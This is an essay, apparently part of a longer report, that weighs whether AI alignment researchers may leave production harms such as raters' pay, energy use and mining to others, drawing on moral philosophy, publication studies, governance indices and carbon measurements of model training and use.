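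Goodin thinks that people with a back-up responsibility should often press their community to act instead of trying to do everything themselves. In a footnote, he returns to the beach example and says that bathers who want to swim without having to worry about rescuing anyone have a duty to appoint a lifeguard. A similar duty seems a fair condition for a narrow mandate. A foundation that funds only alignment could check whether anyone funds work on production harms, and an individual researcher could ask her employer who is responsible for its suppliers' working conditions. Both would take very little time away from alignment.

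Some philosophers would say that Goodin makes special duties too much a matter of convenience. *Two approaches to stakeholder identification* (2004) contrasts his kind of view with a relationship approach, on which a company owes special duties to the groups with which it has particular relationships. On that approach, a lab has duties to its data workers because it uses their labour, even if a charity could help them more cheaply. The two approaches lead to much the same conclusion here, though, because a lab that has the money and can change the contract is also an obvious choice if duties are assigned for the sake of results.

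### Young's social connection model

Iris Marion Young (2005), in *Responsibility and Global Justice*, asks what people owe to workers in a supply chain with whom they have no direct dealings. Her main example is clothing. The American retailer J.C. Penney bought goods through an importer, which passed the specifications to an exporter in the Philippines. The exporter hired a contractor, who used many small factories and people sewing at home. Each firm was under pressure from the one above it, and the factory owner who set the hours could say with some truth that he had little choice.

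Young contrasts two models of responsibility in such a chain. On the liability model, we blame the people who knowingly and voluntarily caused a harm, or make them pay compensation. She keeps this model for cases such as a manager who breaks labour law. But many people help keep an unjust system going just by following its ordinary rules, and it usually makes little sense to blame them. On her social connection model, everyone whose actions contribute to the unjust process shares a responsibility to change it.

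This responsibility is mostly forward-looking. Punishing one factory owner doesn't release the retailers from it, and a shopper can't meet her share by buying her shirts elsewhere. She has to join others, because no one can change the system alone. The workers share the responsibility too, since they know the conditions and have the strongest interest in changing them, but they often need support from people who are better off.

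*Iris Marion Young's "Social Connection Model" of responsibility* (2016) explains that consumers can share political responsibility for sweatshops even though they do nothing morally wrong when they buy clothes. Likewise, an alignment researcher may deserve no blame for her narrow agenda and still have a responsibility to do something about data work outside it.

Young admits that nobody can work on every injustice to which she is connected. In the longer version of the essay, Young (2006) therefore gives four parameters for deciding what to take on:

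- Power is the influence a person has over the process that produces the injustice.
- Privilege is how far she benefits from that process.
- Interest is what she stands to gain or lose if it changes.
- Collective ability is whether she belongs to an organised group that could act together.

The table applies them to data work, assuming a fairly typical person in each job.

| Parameter | Safety researcher at a frontier lab | Safety researcher at a university | Procurement manager at a frontier lab |
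|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Sets some terms in her own studies and can raise concerns about others | Sets terms in her own studies | Negotiates suppliers' terms within a budget set by executives |
| Privilege | High pay and perhaps shares in the company | Cheaper studies and the use of models that others built | A salary and perhaps credit for saving money |
| Interest | Wants careful raters but also a large sample | Wants the same, on a smaller budget | Often does better if prices stay low |
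| Collective ability | Has colleagues whom the company would find hard to replace | Can work through ethics boards and conferences | Has few close colleagues but may know buyers at other firms |

The procurement manager has the clearest responsibility because she has by far the most power over the contracts, but that responsibility may conflict with her interest. She might find it easier to offer better terms if the researchers who use the data told her that rushed raters make more mistakes.

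For the researcher at the lab, privilege and collective ability count more than power. She gains a lot from the company's success, and the company would find it hard to ignore a hundred researchers asking about raters' pay, even if it could easily ignore one. Her share of the responsibility is therefore to raise the matter with colleagues and support the people who can change the contracts, which she could do without studying data work.

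The university researcher has the weakest responsibility for a lab's suppliers, since she has no part in choosing them. She is about as responsible for the raters in her own studies as the lab researcher is for theirs, and perhaps more so, because she deals with the platform directly rather than through a purchasing department. She and other academics could also use conferences to set standards for how researchers treat raters.

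The verdicts would differ less for minerals, since even a lab's procurement manager has little influence over mines. Pressure from several large buyers might achieve more, but a safety researcher would have at most a small part in organising it.

Young gives no way to add up the parameters, so we can't use them to tell whether someone with great privilege and little power has more responsibility than someone in the opposite position. They are more useful for working out what kind of action suits each person. They also give the lab researcher a reason to attend to AI's supply chain before her shoes' supply chain, since she is closer to the people who control AI's.

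Zheng (2018), in *What is My Role in Changing the System?*, agrees with Young that nearly everyone shares responsibility for structural injustice, but derives that responsibility from people's social roles. A teacher, parent or employer follows a set of expectations, and the way many people perform such roles makes up the social structure. A person's responsibility therefore doesn't depend on whether their own conduct would make a measurable difference. The expectations also leave room for judgement, so people can perform their roles in ways that improve the structure.

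Zheng's account suits research well. A scientist who designs a study with human raters is also, in practice, a kind of employer. She can be a better employer through ordinary parts of running a study, such as paying raters for training time or testing how long a task takes before setting a time limit.

### The duty not to contribute to harm

Goodin's bathers did nothing to put the swimmer in danger, but some researchers have contributed to the harms they leave to others. This leads to the most serious objection to the defence, which is that a duty not to contribute to harm stays with the contributor even if someone else could deal with the results far more efficiently.

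Comparative advantage can still determine who carries out the repair. A driver who damages a parked car should leave the bodywork to a mechanic, but she has to pay the bill, even if research is a better use of her time than dealing with the damage. Likewise, a lab can hire a labour specialist to improve its contracts, but the fact that such specialists work elsewhere doesn't justify leaving the contracts unchanged.

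The objection applies most directly to researchers who use data workers in their own experiments. Suppose a researcher asks people to write abusive prompts or read disturbing answers, and gives them no warning or support. If one of them is harmed, the researcher's decisions helped to cause it. Her decisions also help to cause harm if she pays workers for forty minutes when her study takes an hour.

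Low pay is a harder case when the worker accepts the task freely and has no better offer. A defender could say that the researcher has benefited the worker, just less than she could have. Young considers a similar argument about garment workers and accepts that many of them are better off than they were in the countryside. But where normal wages are too low to live on, she thinks this is a reason to reject normal market conditions, not a reason against paying a living wage. People who disagree with Young could still accept that researchers should pay for the full time a task takes.

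Using computing power also contributes to production harms, but less directly. Generating the electricity for an experiment may release carbon dioxide, but no particular person can say that the experiment harmed them. If the lab has already paid for the chips, another team might use them anyway. A researcher who proves theorems with pen and paper barely contributes to these harms. So the objection is much stronger for a badly designed rating task than for an ordinary training run.

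Many alignment researchers never hire raters but work at labs that do. The philosopher Christopher Kutz's *Complicity* (2000) may help here. It argues that someone who intentionally takes part in a joint project can be accountable for the harm its participants do together, even if her own contribution made no difference. A researcher who helps to train a commercial model is part of a joint project that includes buying labels. An academic who downloads the finished model benefits from that work but had no part in producing the model. Kutz's account therefore distinguishes the two researchers more sharply than Young's does.

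It still doesn't show that every employee is to blame for every contract. Zheng lists Kutz's view among those that try to attribute injustice to individuals, and she notes that such accounts must show that the person caused harm knowingly and voluntarily. A researcher may have no idea who labels the company's data. Her ignorance excuses her less once she has read reports about the supplier or chosen not to find out. Even then, the appropriate response to playing a small part in a wrong might be to object to it, which she could do while remaining an alignment researcher.

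### How far the replies succeed

One reply is that a researcher's contribution is too small to matter. This has some force for carbon emissions, although Kutz would say that taking part matters whatever difference one makes. It is a weak argument about raters' pay. Suppose that 40 people each spend five hours on a study, and the researcher pays them $6 an hour when a fair rate would be $15. She saves $1,800, which is very little compared with the industry's spending on data. But each rater loses $45 of the $75 they should have earned, and she alone decided what to pay them.

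Another reply is that the duty belongs to the employer, which signs the contracts, keeps the profits and has the money to change things. This is largely correct for the suppliers of a commercial model, and Goodin's theory and the relationship approach both support it. Yet a company can only meet its duties through the people who work for it, and when a researcher chooses the rate and the time limit for a study, the company acts through her. If she chose neither, she may still have a back-up responsibility when the company does nothing, as Goodin argues, or a share of political responsibility, as Young argues.

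A defender could also appeal to the stakes. Many people who believe in duties not to harm would allow exceptions to prevent a catastrophe, and some alignment researchers think they are preventing one. But such an exception applies only if the harm is necessary. A lab that spends millions on an experiment would find it hard to show that the experiment depended on saving $1,800 in wages. The argument is more plausible for a small non-profit whose whole budget might cover only half as many tasks at fair wages, though it could still run the smaller study.

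The most successful reply to the contribution objection is that how researchers behave is a separate question from what they study. A historian should pay her research assistant properly, but this doesn't oblige her to write labour history. Similarly, an alignment researcher can treat her raters well and limit the computing power she wastes even if every paper she writes is about deception in language models. The objection therefore places conditions on how she works, but it doesn't show that AI safety has to include research on data work, energy or mining.

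Critics could answer that buying labour fairly takes knowledge as well as good intentions. Someone has to find out what a living wage is for people on a given platform, or how long they can moderate violent material before it affects them. If that knowledge is missing, a field that depends on raters should help to pay for it, just as Goodin's bathers should pay for a lifeguard. But labour researchers and psychologists could do the work. Funding them would modestly widen what the field pays for without changing most alignment researchers' agendas.

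### Which facts the moral verdict needs

One lab might have a named team that sets minimum pay for data workers, checks that suppliers comply, and can end a contract if they don't. An alignment researcher there can leave the company's suppliers to that team and attend only to the terms of her own studies. At another lab, the purchasing department might look for the lowest price while nobody checks working conditions. A researcher there has reason to ask colleagues to join her in raising the matter.

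Moral argument can distinguish these cases, but it can't establish which is more common or whether other research fields cover production harms well enough for a funder to leave them out. How much an individual researcher should do also depends on whether managers listen to staff and whether past pressure has improved anyone's pay. If speaking up never achieves anything, she could reasonably stop after trying. How much she should limit her use of computing power depends on how far the lab's emissions fall when she runs fewer experiments.

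Some of the disagreement would remain even if we knew all those facts. Someone who thinks only about total welfare will weigh the harm to a rater like any other harm, while someone who thinks that contributing to a harm is worse than failing to prevent one will give it extra weight. They can agree that the researcher should pay her raters for the full hour, because it costs so little. They are more likely to disagree about whether a lab researcher should give up a year of promising alignment work to win better terms for thousands of data workers.

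## Research agendas and publication records: who covers the harms of production

Safety researchers have published lists of the problems they think their field should solve, and other researchers have counted the topics that safety researchers and people in neighbouring fields write about. These records are evidence on premise 4 of the defence, that other people already deal with production harms or will. The lists also show whether the people who defined the field's scope considered comparative advantage.

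### How research agendas set their scope

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), written by six researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, is an early agenda that influenced much later work. It deals with accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend. Its running example is a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room, or switch off its own camera so that it finds no mess to clean.

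In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), Amodei and colleagues say they "strongly support work on privacy, security, fairness, economics, and policy", and then turn to accidents. The list includes neither energy use nor the treatment of labellers, though "economics" could perhaps cover pay. The omission was easier to understand in 2016, when companies trained models on a far smaller scale. Amodei and colleagues chose problems that were ready for experiments and wanted to get away from speculation about superintelligent machines, so their reason was closer to tractability than to comparative advantage.

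Five years later, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) defined the field as machine-learning research that makes the technology's adoption more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". A long-tail risk is a rare event that does great damage. The paper concentrated on problems that greater capabilities would make worse, or that would otherwise become harder during the decade.

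Some production harms could pass that test, since companies have generally used more electricity and data to train more capable models. But a survey of labellers' pay falls outside the definition, however much it matters, because it isn't machine-learning research. A training method that halves electricity use would qualify as machine-learning research. The definition therefore sorts work by research method at least as much as by kind of harm.

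Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that competing companies often put low costs and speed ahead of safety. Their example is Boeing's 737 MAX, whose two crashes killed 346 people. The same pressure could lead a lab to buy the cheapest data labels available, so their warning is also a reason to study data work.

Neither of these two agendas assigns production harms to better-placed people when it sets out its scope. The comparative-advantage defence offers a justification for boundaries that researchers drew on other grounds. It could still be a good justification, but its defenders can't claim that the field divided the labour by first working out who should do what.

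Official accounts of AI safety differ in scope, and only some include environmental harm. The International AI Safety Report of January 2025, written by experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has sections on bias and environmental risks, although Roytburg and Miller cite it as largely neglecting bias and fairness. A month later the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities from the same year, covers assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them once they are in use. Those headings leave little room for data work or mining.

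### The case for a wider field

Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, compared three of the 2016 agenda's problems with real failures. In one, a self-driving Uber on a test drive hit and killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The operator had been looking at her phone. American accident investigators found that Uber's managers rarely checked the recordings of operators' behaviour, and blamed an inadequate safety culture.

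The death was a behaviour harm, because the car failed to recognise the pedestrian. But the operator was also there to help produce data for later models, and the way her employer supervised that work contributed to the accident. An alignment researcher who ignores the conditions of data collection could therefore miss a cause of the harms she studies.

Raji and Dobbe also think the 2016 agenda defines side effects too narrowly, as things a system does on the way to its goal, such as breaking a vase. They argue that designers' choices have side effects before the system does anything. They call these "harms of production" and include the use of millions of people's faces to train facial recognition, the exploitation of poorly paid annotators, and the climate effects of storing data and running computers. A better objective function might stop a robot from breaking vases, but it wouldn't raise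 the pay of someone who labelled its training footage for a few dollars a day.

Raji and Dobbe also discuss who can make a company respond. Netflix released viewing records for a competition to improve its recommendations, and subscribers sued over their privacy. Raji and Dobbe doubt that Netflix would have been so willing to compromise without the unusually strong protection that American law gives video records. This matters for premise 4 because leaving a harm to others is more reasonable when they can force a company to act.

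The criticism is right about vocabulary, but Raji and Dobbe give production harms only a paragraph, and they don't examine any particular labelling contract the way they examine the Uber crash. They also describe labour conditions without trying to show that machine-learning researchers are the right people to improve them.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini make a more general argument for a wide field, by comparing three ways of organising it:

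- In the Safe Scenario, the community ranks research projects by how much harm from AI each can be expected to prevent.
- In the Catastrophic Scenario, it ranks them by how much they reduce catastrophic harm from future systems.
- In the Engineering Scenario, it considers every kind of harm but requires researchers to use engineering methods.

Policymakers choose which experts to consult in the same way. Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect the Safe Scenario to prevent the most harm, because the other two sideline some useful projects before anyone has assessed their merits.

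They also point out that small and large harms can have a common cause. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in its training text, so someone who studies one may learn about the other. They add that researchers can test ideas much more easily on existing systems. In the Catastrophic Scenario, a study of an existing model counts as safety research only if its results will carry over to future ones. Two teams might run the same experiments, and only the team that wrote about future systems would get credit for safety research.

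A community that correctly ranks every project by the harm it prevents will necessarily do at least as well as one that chooses from a shorter list. But real communities can't rank projects so accurately, and comparing labellers' wages with a small change in the risk of catastrophe for every grant would take a lot of effort. A rough rule such as "study how models misbehave" might work better than trying to rank everything, depending on how much valuable work the rule excludes.

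The argument from common causes is also stronger for some production harms than for others. Cobalt mining and deception in language models share hardly any causes. Data work is a better candidate for joint study, because a rater given too little time may reward a bad answer.

Adopting the wider definition wouldn't alter anyone's comparative advantage, so the field would still have to decide who does which work. But it could change who gets money and attention. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that a discipline's boundaries affect whom researchers work with and whom politicians treat as experts. A labour economist who counts as a safety researcher has a better chance of getting a safety grant and of being heard when a government consults the field. The wider definition therefore gives funders and conference organisers more reason to change what they do than it gives individual interpretability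 researchers.

### How often safety and ethics researchers work together

The split between AI safety and AI ethics is the closest these researchers have to an agreed division of labour. To measure it, Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 phrases typical of safety research, such as "reward hacking", and 102 typical of ethics, such as "algorithmic bias". They then used a language model to remove papers mainly about something else, which left 6,442. In a sample of 120 decisions, two human checkers agreed with the model 91% and 94% of the time.

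Classified by the phrases in them, 2,874 papers were purely about safety, 2,959 were purely about ethics, and 609 were mixed. Roytburg and Miller mapped a co-authorship network and found that 83.1% of the links joined researchers on the same side. With two groups of similar size, random pairing would give about half.

Another of their results makes the division look less stark. Of the 4,564 people in the network, all with at least two papers, 51% had a mixed record. Yet the published figures (83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers) agree exactly if everyone counted belongs to one side or the other. This suggests Roytburg and Miller either left the mixed authors out of this calculation or assigned each to the nearer side. Both choices would tend to hide people who connect the two fields.

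They also counted how many steps of co-authorship separate one researcher from another. The table gives the share of pairs that are five or fewer steps apart.

| Pair of researchers | Connected within five steps |
|---|---|
| Safety and safety | 23.6% |
| Ethics and ethics | 15.0% |
| Safety and ethics | 16.9% |

When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random, the figure for pairs from opposite sides was 21.5%, so there is some separation. But ethics researchers are, on average, slightly better connected to safety researchers than to each other. They seem to work in scattered groups, which accounts for some of the distance between the fields.

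Links between safety and ethics research depend heavily on a few authors, but mostly because of the structure of the whole network rather than the boundary between the two fields. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, which Roytburg and Miller take as a sign that the connection is fragile. When the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, the figure was still 52.9%.

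The choice of phrases is a greater limitation for production harms. The ethics list includes "labor rights", "worker surveillance" and "environmental justice", but nothing about energy, carbon, water or mining. The search would usually miss a paper measuring the electricity used to train a model unless the paper also contained one of the listed phrases. The counts therefore can't establish that ethics researchers cover the harms that safety researchers leave out.

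Co-authorship is also a poor guide to whether a division of labour is sensible. Groups that never write together might still cover every important harm between them and read each other's results, and groups that always write together might all ignore mining. Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship because it shows active collaboration, and they acknowledge that it misses other kinds of intellectual exchange. If the defence relies on each group responding to the other's work, sparse collaboration is a mild reason for doubt, but researchers can learn of a gap without co-authoring a paper. Distinguishing specialisation from neglect requires knowing how much work anyone is doing on each harm.

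### What the safety literature covers

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) examined what safety papers are about. They searched two large databases in November 2023, followed references from eleven influential papers, and selected 383 papers for close reading. They set out to show that AI safety is much wider than the fear of human extinction, and they succeeded. They sorted the risks into eight types, including adversarial attacks, a lack of monitoring, and unsafe exploration, where a system does damage while learning by trial and error.

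None of the eight types is a production harm. The most common, noise and outliers, comes close. It includes research on training a reliable model when some labels are wrong. Researchers in this area treat a bad label as a technical problem to work around, although the label may be wrong because the person who chose it had only ten seconds.

The review's design partly explains why production harms are missing. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh excluded papers that didn't present a clear need for safe algorithms, which would have ruled out a study of labellers' wages. They intended to cover the whole life of an AI system, but their search terms for the end of that life, such as "erase" and "delete", are better at finding papers on removing data from a model than papers on discarded chips. Their results show that research on safe algorithms deals with far more than extinction, but are weaker evidence about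 whether people in other fields study production harms.

### Whether researchers in other fields fill the gap

*The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* gives a better picture of those other fields. Its three authors reviewed 1,291 studies published from 2010 through 2024 in economics, engineering, medicine, philosophy and several other subjects. They distinguished the effects of computing itself, including hardware and the work that goes into training data, from the effects of particular uses and from wider changes in society. The study counts in the table are approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

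| Source of the effect | Studies of the environment | Studies of human well-being |
|---|---|---|
| Making and running AI | 31% (about 160) | 1% (about 8) |
| Particular uses of AI | 58% (about 300) | 55% (about 420) |
| Wider changes in society | 11% (about 60) | 44% (about 340) |

Researchers have therefore done a fair amount of work on how production harms the environment, but hardly any on how it harms people. The few well-being studies in the top row cover insecure data work in poorer countries, people who provide data without payment, and communities near mines and large facilities.

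Even the environmental research is uneven. Energy use and carbon dioxide account for 72% of the coverage, fewer than 5% of the studies consider water, and research on materials or land is rare. Of the environmental studies of computing, 69% gave a positive overall picture, because many emphasised improvements in efficiency. A paper on a more efficient chip is useful, but its author may have no interest in whether a data centre is straining a town's water supply.

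Eight studies is almost certainly an undercount of the world's research on the social side. The reviewers considered only work in English and searched for studies of AI's effects. A sociologist who writes about "crowdwork" may never present it as an effect of AI, and most research on cobalt mines concerns mining in general. But even if the reviewers found only one in ten of the relevant studies, there would be only about 80 in fifteen years, compared with the 2,874 safety papers that Roytburg and Miller counted at twelve conferences in less than six years. The comparison is rough because the two counts used different methods.

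Because this literature is so small, even a small shift in effort could make a visible difference. One per cent of those safety papers is 29, more than three times the number of well-being studies the reviewers found on making and running AI. This is a reason for a funder to pay a few labour researchers to study the subject.

### What governments and campaigners cover

A study of low pay can raise pay only if somebody acts on it. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) looked for AI laws, strategies and other official frameworks in 135 countries up to September 2025, and for evidence that governments were carrying them out.

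| Subject | Countries with a framework |
|---|---|
| Retraining and new skills | 72 |
| Protection of workers | 39 |
| Environmental effects of AI | 36 |

Only six of the 36 environmental frameworks have legal force. Few governments require companies to disclose how much energy or water their AI systems use, although some have set standards for buildings. Viet Nam, for example, wants new data centres to have a power usage effectiveness below 1.4. This measure is a site's total electricity use divided by the amount that reaches the computing equipment, so a lower number means less goes to cooling and other overheads.

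The figure for workers probably overstates how well data workers are protected. Adams and colleagues use the category for several problems, including job losses and surveillance by employers, and a country could have rules on those without mentioning people who label data. But general laws can protect people even when no AI policy exists. For example, a limit on a power station's emissions applies whether the station supplies a data centre or a steelworks.

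The protections are also weakest where much of the data work takes place. Adams and colleagues counted each policy area covered by a country's frameworks as a case, and found that 78% of cases in the Global South were non-binding, compared with 42% in the Global North. Across all the areas they studied, they found evidence of implementation in 55% of cases with an active framework, and in 45% of such cases in the Global South. Data labellers in those countries may therefore be covered by a national AI strategy that nobody can enforce for them.

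Campaigners don't fill this gap. The index records 615 initiatives by civil-society organisations, but few of these organisations work on AI's environmental impact. One difficulty is that data-centre operators don't publish the figures that would separate AI from their other computing. An employee with access to those figures could press the company from the inside to publish them, which an outside campaigner can't do.

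Vilas Dhar, the president of a foundation that supports work on AI, blames funders as well as governments. In a foreword to the index, he writes that his field has preferred to fund literacy campaigns and meetings, and has been slower to fund independent oversight and remedies for harms. This is one insider's judgement, but it is a reason not to assume that philanthropists outside AI safety will automatically fund whatever safety funders leave out.

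### Why production harms get so little attention

One explanation is that many safety researchers trained in mathematics, computer science or analytic philosophy, where people can go far without learning anything about ore, power grids or labour law. They may have left out production harms without ever considering whether to include them.

Researchers' technical training is a more convincing explanation for the neglect of data work than for the neglect of environmental harms. According to the 2026 review, most environmental research on AI has come from engineering and computer science. Programmers can measure the electricity that a training run uses, and many have. Researchers usually have to study data work through interviews, surveys and contracts.

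Money could also influence the choice of subject. A funder with a stake in a frontier lab has some reason to prefer research on making the lab's products safer to research on whether the lab is growing too fast. But a possible conflict of interest doesn't show that anyone has acted on it. Comparing the grants of funders with and without such stakes would give better evidence. Two of the six people who wrote the 2016 agenda worked at universities, and they signed the same list of problems as their colleagues at Google and OpenAI.

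The field's history offers a simpler explanation. Roytburg and Miller trace AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who feared that a superintelligent machine could destroy humanity. Someone who joins the field because of that fear will want to work on preventing extinction, whatever her training and whoever pays her. She may have thought about data workers and decided that extinction matters more.

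Roytburg and Miller also describe a complaint engineers sometimes make, that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" in AI ethics are hard to turn into instructions for building a model. This complaint hardly applies to many production harms, because a minimum hourly rate, payment for training time and a published figure for water use are more precise than "human values", which alignment researchers have spent years trying to specify.

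A different criticism is that the field ignores physical limits. Shortages of energy or metals, or a damaged climate, might weaken the institutions that are supposed to oversee AI, and a safety method that works in a stable country could fail in an unstable one. This is a serious possibility, but it concerns how AI systems and their overseers would behave under stress, which alignment researchers could study without widening their mandate. It gives them no special reason to work on the harm a mine does to people who live nearby.

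### Specialisation for some harms, neglect for others

The case for a division of labour is strongest for energy use. People with suitable skills have published well over a hundred studies on the environmental effects of computing, and an alignment researcher who joined them would probably add little. Water, land and materials have had much less attention, but hydrologists and mining specialists still seem better placed to study them than interpretability researchers.

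The defence is weakest for data work. Little research on AI's effects covers it. Fewer than a third of the countries in the index have any framework for protecting workers from AI's effects, and many of the frameworks in the countries where labellers live have no legal force. Unions and workers' associations are active but have no authority over labs' contracts. Goodin's back-up duty therefore applies where a lab has put nobody in charge of its data workers' conditions.

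Research doesn't remove a harm, even one as widely studied as energy use. Engineers outside the labs can estimate how much electricity a training run consumes, but the labs decide how many runs to start and how large to make them.

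## Energy measurements: how much AI researchers' own choices change

A lab's energy use depends on the choices of many people with different jobs. Premise 3, that alignment researchers have no special leverage, is easiest to test on energy use, because anyone with the right figures can calculate how much energy a choice would save.

### From chips to tonnes of carbon dioxide

Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, work out the emissions from training a model with two formulas:

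energy = number of processors × power of each × hours × data-centre overhead

emissions = energy × carbon intensity of the electricity

The overhead is the site's power usage effectiveness. Carbon intensity is the amount of carbon dioxide released for each kilowatt-hour (kWh).

Suppose a research team runs 1,000 accelerators, the chips that do most of AI's calculations, for 30 days (720 hours). Each draws 0.7 kilowatts, and overhead multiplies the energy use by 1.1. The team uses 1,000 × 0.7 × 720 × 1.1 = 554,400 kWh, or about 554 megawatt-hours (MWh). This causes about 222 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions on a grid that emits 0.4 kg per kWh, or about 28 tonnes on a very clean grid that emits 0.05 kg per kWh.

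All the world's data centres used roughly 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, so this experiment is about one part in 875,000 of the total. The team's choices can still matter, contrary to what a defender of the narrow mandate might conclude, because leverage also depends on the effort involved, and a small share of a huge total can be a lot for one person. Moving the experiment to the clean grid would avoid 194 tonnes of emissions, compared with about 180 tonnes for a whole passenger jet flying from San Francisco to New York and back, by Patterson and colleagues' estimate. A researcher who could make the move by changing a setting would avoid more emissions in a minute than most people can in years.

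### How much each choice matters

Patterson and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, compared two ways of training a translation model to the same accuracy. One used graphics chips, an average American data centre and a 2017 design called the Transformer. The other used Google's own chips, a Google data centre in Iowa and a newer design. Emissions fell from 136 kg to 2.4 kg, a factor of 57.

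A year later, *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) gave typical ranges for the same four choices.

| Choice | Reduction in the 2021 example | Typical range given in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Model design | 1.2 times | 5–10 times |
| Processor | 6.2 times | 2–5 times |
| Efficiency of the data centre | 1.4 times | 1.4–2 times |
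| Location and source of electricity | 5.4 times | 5–10 times |

The first three choices reduce energy use, and the last reduces only emissions. Multiplying the upper ends of the ranges gives the paper's headline figures of up to 100 times less energy and 1,000 times less carbon. The lower ends give 14 times less energy and 70 times less carbon.

The 5.4 in the Iowa example came from clean power that Google had bought on the same grid for the same hours. Iowa's grid was slightly dirtier than the American average (0.478 kg per kWh against 0.429), and the figure fell to 0.080 only after Patterson and colleagues subtracted those purchases. Without them, the whole improvement would have been between nine and ten times instead of 57. Much of the credit therefore belongs to the people who signed the power contracts.

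The same was true of larger models. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 10,000 chips for about 15 days, which used 1,287 MWh and released an estimated 552 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. Training Google's GLaM a year and a half later released about 14 times less, because it used 2.8 times less energy and its electricity in Oklahoma was about five times cleaner.

Some researchers could choose where to train. After reading drafts of the 2021 paper, several colleagues at Google moved the training of a large language model to a data centre with a smaller footprint. Reviewers objected that this would push other work onto dirtier sites. Patterson and colleagues replied that data centres have idle capacity, that companies can expand them, and that demand for clean power funds more of it. This reply is reasonable if a company has spare chips, but not if its cleanest site is already full.

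### Measurements of models in use

Both papers concentrate on training, though the first cites an estimate from the chip company Nvidia that 80–90% of machine-learning work is inference, the use of a finished model. Two developers have published measurements of the resources needed to answer a user. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers Google's Gemini assistant, and *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (Mistral AI, 2025) covers the French company's model Large 2.

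| | Google | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Median text prompt in May 2025 | Reply of 400 tokens (roughly 300 words) |
| Carbon dioxide equivalent | 0.03 g | 1.14 g |
| Water | 0.26 mL | 45 mL |
| Treatment of electricity | Subtracts clean power that Google bought | Uses the local grid's emissions |
| Making the hardware | Included | Included |
| Training | Left out | Not part of the figure per reply |
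| Users' own devices | Left out | Left out |

Google's prompt used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh), less energy than a television uses in nine seconds. The accelerators took 0.14 Wh, and the rest went to other parts of the computers, idle machines held in reserve, and overhead. A narrower method, which counted only busy accelerators in the most efficient data centres, gave 0.10 Wh.

Mistral's carbon figure is 38 times Google's, but part of the gap comes from carbon accounting. In 2024, Google's electricity averaged 345 g of carbon dioxide per kWh before the company subtracted its clean-power purchases and 94 g afterwards. If Elsworth and colleagues had used the higher number, their result would have been about 0.09 g, and Mistral's figure would have been about 12 times theirs. The models and reply lengths also differ, so the comparison is weak evidence of which company is cleaner.

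Elsworth and colleagues chose to report Google's median because a minority of prompts use far more energy than the rest and would raise the average. Multiplying that median, 0.24 Wh, by the number of prompts would therefore probably underestimate the total.

Mistral also reported total emissions of 20,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for Large 2 "after 18 months of usage", but under a heading about training. The Decoder's *Mistral AI publishes the first comprehensive life cycle assessment* takes the figure to cover both training and use. Carbone 4, the consultancy that did the assessment, describes it in *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI* (2025) as covering the whole life cycle, which fits that reading. Quoting the figure as emissions from training alone may therefore overstate them.

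A clean grid cuts a smaller share of training emissions when the estimate includes making the hardware. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, 2026) reports that most published estimates focus on the energy used in operation. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (Morand, Névéol and Ligozat, 2025) estimated that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took 32.8 million kWh and caused about 15,000 tonnes of emissions, including 3,300 from making the hardware. If the electricity had produced 0.05 kg of emissions per kWh, the total would have been about 5,000 tonnes, two-thirds of it from manufacturing. The total would have fallen threefold, while emissions from electricity alone would have fallen more than sevenfold. Nearly all the depletion of metals also came from manufacturing, so no choice of grid would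 have reduced it much.

### Designers, site staff and safety researchers

People who design models can greatly reduce the energy they use. Between May 2024 and May 2025, the energy used by Gemini's median prompt fell by a factor of 33. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to improvements in the models and 1.4 to keeping machines busier. The real saving may be smaller, because they define the median by the model that answers the middle prompt. Moving most users to a smaller model would lower that median sharply even if the hardest prompts used as much energy as before.

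The staff who choose sites and sign power contracts achieved less in that year, cutting emissions per kWh by a factor of 1.4. But with their earlier decisions included, Google's purchases had by then cut its reported emissions per kWh by a factor of 3.7. More efficient buildings would help less, because Google's average overhead is 1.09 and a perfect data centre would save only another 8%. *The fallacy of sustainable Generative AI* (Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2026) gives an average of 1.36 from early EU reports, so other data centres have more room to improve.

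Overhead can also be a misleading target, because it is a ratio. Suppose a site's computers use 100 units of electricity and its cooling uses 20, for an overhead of 1.2. Better software cuts the computers' use to 50 and the cooling to 15. The site now uses 65 units instead of 120, but its overhead has risen to 1.3, so a manager whose bonus depended on the ratio would have a reason not to make the change.

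Safety researchers' effect on energy use is harder to estimate, because it is unclear how much computing they use. The 2022 paper combines research, development, testing and production at Google, and neither it nor the Gemini study gives a separate figure for safety teams. We can only calculate savings for hypothetical shares. If safety experiments took 2% of a lab's energy, halving their energy use would save 1% of the lab's total. If they took 20%, it would save 10%.

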